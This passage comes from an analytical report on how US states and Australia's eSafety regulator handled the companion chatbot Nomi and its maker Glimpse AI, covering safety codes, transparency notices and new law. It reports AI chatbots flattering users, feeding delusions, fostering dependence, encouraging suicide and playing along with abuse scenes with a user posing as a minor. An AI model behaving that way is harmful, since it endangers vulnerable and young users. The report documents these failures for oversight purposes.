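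The laws differ most in who could have acted on Nowatzki's screenshots. California's SB 243 relies on lawsuits by people who have suffered an injury, and he had not, so he could not have sued. New York's attorney general could have opened a case without waiting for a victim, which makes New York's law the bigger threat to a small app with troubling test results and no known injuries.

### Attorneys general and Congress

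In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote jointly to more than a dozen AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. Nomi, a very small company, received the letter along with Google, Meta and OpenAI. The letter shows that state enforcers had noticed Nomi, but it isn't evidence that the company shaped a law.

In Washington, the Senate testimony of Garcia and A.F. was about Character.AI, the same company whose cases had carried the argument in Sacramento.

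## How did Nomi become a case for Australia's online safety regulator?

Australia dealt with Nomi more directly than the American states did. In October 2025, eSafety legally required Glimpse AI to explain how it protected children, and five months later it published a summary of the company's answers. By then two Australian academics had cited tests of Nomi in calling for regulation, but eSafety had begun work on the relevant rules before either test.

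### What the advocates asked for

In an April 2025 article in The Conversation, Ciriello urged lawmakers to consider banning AI companions that foster emotional connections without "essential safeguards", including detecting mental health crises and directing users to professional help. He also wanted regulators to impose large fines on companies whose chatbots incite illegal acts, and to shut down repeat offenders. He wrote that eSafety had promised to do this but had not yet cracked down on any AI companion.

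A company could avoid Ciriello's proposed ban by adding what amounts to a crisis protocol, so the ban is milder than it sounds. Nomi would not have met that condition in September 2025, when it still wasn't referring users to help. The fines would be harder to design because Ciriello got his worst results by pushing the bot, and a regulator would have to decide how much pushing a company's safeguards should withstand.

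In ABC's *'We should kill him'* (2025), the report on McCarthy's test, Henry Fraser welcomed eSafety's new codes but saw gaps in them. He thought the risk also comes from "what it feels like to talk to a chatbot", so he called for anti-addiction measures and reminders that the bot is not human. He didn't want to get rid of companions, and thought doctors might one day prescribe them and monitor their use. McCarthy also opposed an outright ban on AI chatbots, though he wanted protections for young people.

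California was a weaker model than Fraser suggested. He said its law had come in the week before, but Newsom had not yet signed the bill, SB 243, and legislators had already dropped its limits on addictive rewards and narrowed its reminders.

McCarthy's test also gives little support for reminding users that they are talking to software, since he, like Nowatzki, already knew that. Fraser's proposals address emotional dependence, a slower harm that one recorded session can't demonstrate.

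He and Ciriello later took up that harm with the psychologist Jessica Szczuka in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026). They called reminders that a chatbot isn't human cheap and worthwhile but insufficient, because people can know this and still become intensely attached to the chatbot. They cited the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, along with several other cases, as the incidents that had alerted regulators and the public. They did not include the Nomi tests, although Ciriello had run one himself.

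### The codes came first

In July 2024, eSafety told the online industry to draft codes that would protect children from pornography and other unsuitable material. The industry submitted drafts in February and March 2025. According to eSafety, its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, replied in April that the drafts did not do enough about chatbots "simulating sexualised interactions with children".

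Ciriello's article appeared the same month and could have contributed to that reply. But Inman Grant described her objections as in line with her earlier feedback. When she announced in June that she had asked for stronger protections, she cited reports from school nurses. According to eSafety, the nurses had reported that children as young as 10 were spending up to five hours a day with chatbots.

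She registered the last six codes on 9 September 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia Phase 2 Online Safety Codes registered by eSafety Commissioner* (2025). ABC's report on McCarthy came out the following week, so it cannot have prompted them. eSafety's announcement, *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, does not mention Nomi, but quotes Inman Grant referring to reports of chatbots encouraging suicidal thoughts in children "with tragic consequences". That fits the deaths of Sewell and Adam Raine much better than the Nomi tests, in which nobody was hurt.

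ABC was not quite right when it said that companies like Nomi faced no specific Australian laws on the harms their chatbots can cause. Older standards already covered child sexual exploitation material, which in Australia includes text, so eSafety could probably have acted on the abuse scenes in Ciriello's test without a new code.

The new Age-Restricted Material Codes cover material that may be lawful for adults but is unsuitable for children. Companion chatbots fall under the code for "designated internet services", a broad category that also includes pornography sites and file storage. According to Fraser and colleagues, a company must first assess the risk that its system will generate sexually explicit content, self-harm material or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, it must use age assurance to control access and monitor whether this works. If the risk is medium, it can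 choose between age assurance and safeguards against harmful output. Companies must also handle complaints, report to eSafety every year and appoint trust and safety staff.

Nomi would presumably count as high-risk because it offers explicit role-play, so entering a false birth date, as Ciriello did, should no longer be enough to get in. A separate code requires app stores to rate apps properly and check users' ages before they download 18+ apps. That could correct Nomi's 12+ rating on Google Play, but it wouldn't cover the website, which Ciriello used.

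The codes do less for adults. Nowatzki, at 46, would have passed any age check. The most useful part for him would have been the duty to provide "appropriate crisis and mental health information and services", which eSafety quoted Inman Grant as mentioning when the codes took effect. A company that ignores a direction to comply with a code risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

### Why Glimpse AI received a notice

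eSafety sent transparency notices on 16 October 2025 to Glimpse AI, Character Technologies and the makers of two other companion apps, Chai and Chub AI. It asked how they were meeting the Basic Online Safety Expectations. The government cannot enforce the expectations themselves, but eSafety can enforce the duty to answer, with penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to eSafety. The lawyers Gordon and Levitan (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, gave a maximum of A$49.5 million, which is eSafety's figure for the codes.

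Even the smaller penalty can be hard to collect. eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), briefing notes released under freedom of information law, records that X and Telegram did not pay fines of A$610,500 and A$957,780, respectively, over earlier notices. Glimpse AI, a tiny company based overseas, might have ignored its notice for some time without consequence, but it answered.

The briefing notes also list what eSafety considers when it chooses recipients: Australian usage, publicly available safety information, and the chance to improve a company's understanding of Australian rules. eSafety generally limits a round to four companies so that it can review the answers promptly.

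Usage explains the choice of Character.AI much better than the choice of Nomi. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 5% had ever used Character.AI and 0.3% had used Nomi. The Nomi figure is about six children, which would scale to roughly 7,500 nationwide, but six is too few for a reliable estimate. eSafety still described all four apps as among the most popular companions with Australian children, which is possible because only 8% had used any companion.

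The public safety information is a more likely reason. By October 2025 it included tests by two Australians, Ciriello and McCarthy, that the national broadcaster covered. These tests probably helped put Nomi on the list, although eSafety did not mention them in its explanations. In 2026 Ciriello disclosed that he holds an honorary advisory position with eSafety. He did not say when it began, and there is no evidence that he suggested Nomi. eSafety cautioned that sending notices to these four services did not mean it was more concerned about them than about others.

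### What Glimpse AI told the regulator

eSafety published its findings on 24 March 2026. Except for the survey figures, they describe the companies' practices from July to September 2025.

| | Nomi | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated trust and safety staff | 0 of 7 employees | 37, including contractors |
| Referral to help when a prompt mentions self-harm | No | Yes |
| Models with no check of prompts for self-harm | 50% | 0% |
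| Models with no check of prompts for new child sexual abuse material | 33% | 0% |
| Red-teaming | Some models | All models in use |
| Confirmed user reports about self-harm | 2 | 642 |
| Australian children who had ever used the app | 0.3% | 5% |

The safety staffing gap is less serious than it looks. Character.AI had one trust and safety worker for every 1.4 million downloads, going by its February 2025 total. A single dedicated employee would have given Nomi one for every 120,000. Glimpse AI said its staff spent time on safety, but it assigned nobody specifically to that work. That is understandable in a company of seven, but it means that nobody's main job is to notice when a model has started giving advice on suicide.

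The user reports don't show that Nomi was safer. The two companies had similar rates, about 17 reports per million downloads for Nomi and 13 for Character.AI, and Nomi's two reports are too few for a reliable comparison. eSafety counted only reports that the companies had confirmed as breaches of their terms of service, so the gap in Nomi's terms on suicide and self-harm may have kept some complaints out of the count.

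The missing prompt checks are more worrying because the unchecked half of Nomi's models included its proprietary model, which presumably writes the conversations. eSafety's percentages for Nomi are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests that the service used six models and checked prompts for self-harm on three. Those three were probably image and video models, since Glimpse AI said it used keyword blocklists on those. In that case, Nomi would have checked requests for pictures of self-harm but not typed messages about suicide.

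Glimpse AI relied on the model itself to detect distress. The company could not tell eSafety how accurate its filters were because it had stopped recording error rates for some tools and did not know them for others.

eSafety's account of whether Nomi checked its models' output is contradictory. In the text, the regulator writes that Nomi had no tool for catching self-harm material on 17% of its models. In the description of the accompanying chart, it writes that Nomi had such a tool on 17% and none on 83%. For pornography, the share without a tool is 33% in the text and 67% in the chart. Someone probably swapped the checked and unchecked shares in one of the two places, and eSafety had not corrected the page by May 2026. If Nomi used six models, either one or five of them lacked an output check for self-harm. Neither version makes clear whether the chat model had one.

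Some of the most serious findings concern child sexual abuse material. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate it, which eSafety did not consider appropriate for unlawful material. Glimpse AI also did not state that it reported such material to the police or to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. American companies are legally required to report any they find to the center.

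eSafety did not test any of these answers. The damaging ones are fairly credible, because Glimpse AI had no reason to invent them. The reassuring ones need more caution. The company said, for example, that it permanently banned or suspended users whom it found to be under age. But McCarthy told his bot that he was 15, and by his account it replied that it "did not care". Both statements could be true if Glimpse AI did not look for users' ages in their chats, but then it would seldom have found anyone to ban.

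### What has changed since the notices?

Glimpse AI added the hidden instruction and also promised "further age assurance functionality", for which eSafety gave no date. The other three companies had done more by March 2026. Character.AI had introduced age assurance in Australia and removed open-ended chat for under-18s there, and Chai had ended free access to its chatbots. Chub AI had left the country on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was preparing its notice. Its withdrawal cut off Australian children from a risky service, along with any adults who valued it.

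eSafety has not publicly taken action against Nomi under the codes. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* did not name the app or its maker as of 20 November 2026. The regulator withheld some names, but those entries probably concern other kinds of service. Two of them, from May and June 2026, fall under the code that covers companions. The May direction went to a "nudify" service, which makes fake sexual images from photos of real people, according to eSafety (2026). The June entry cites the same clauses on generated material and online pornography, so it probably concerns something similar.

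This doesn't show that Nomi complies. A regulator with limited staff would reasonably start with services that exist to make fake nudes, and in *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, eSafety promises enforcement only for "systemic non-compliance".

On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation, which will replace the industry codes and sets fines of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The September draft would also have replaced the Basic Online Safety Expectations, as Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) explained. The law covers AI chatbot providers, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*.

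In October, the lower house expanded the bill's list of harms to include chatbot behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy" and fosters a child's dependence in place of human relationships. The independent MP Kate Chaney proposed the change. *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian story, does not mention Nomi. It links the government's support to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's alarm at people who call a chatbot their best friend.

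The amendment comes closer than the codes to what Fraser and Ciriello wanted, because it covers users' relationships with chatbots as well as the content. But it protects only children, and it does not stop them from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* points out. Nomi sells emotional intimacy to all its users, so its compliance would depend heavily on keeping children out.

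Fraser and colleagues had called the Australian code the most balanced of the approaches they compared, though Ciriello's role at eSafety is a reason to discount the praise a little. They still wanted a general duty of care, because a list of specific risks will miss harms that nobody has anticipated. They warned that Britain had started with the same aim and ended up with fairly specific rules. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, made the opposite complaint about the Australian bill, attacking it for relying on "undefined concepts of harm". Both concerns are reasonable. A broad duty could cover a danger like Crystal's unprompted messages, which no one had thought to list, but a company with seven employees may struggle to work out in advance what the duty requires.

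Glimpse AI's small size probably won't exempt it from the Digital Duty of Care law. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that communications minister Anika Wells said the law would leave out low-risk small businesses, and gave the website of a café or bookkeeper as an example. The company's answers to eSafety make Nomi hard to describe as low-risk.

The law also gives Australians a private right of action. Information Age reported that they will be able to claim damages for harm from AI as well as social media, but the same article also described the right as one for social media users. If the right does extend to AI, an Australian harmed by a Nomi chatbot could sue Glimpse AI.
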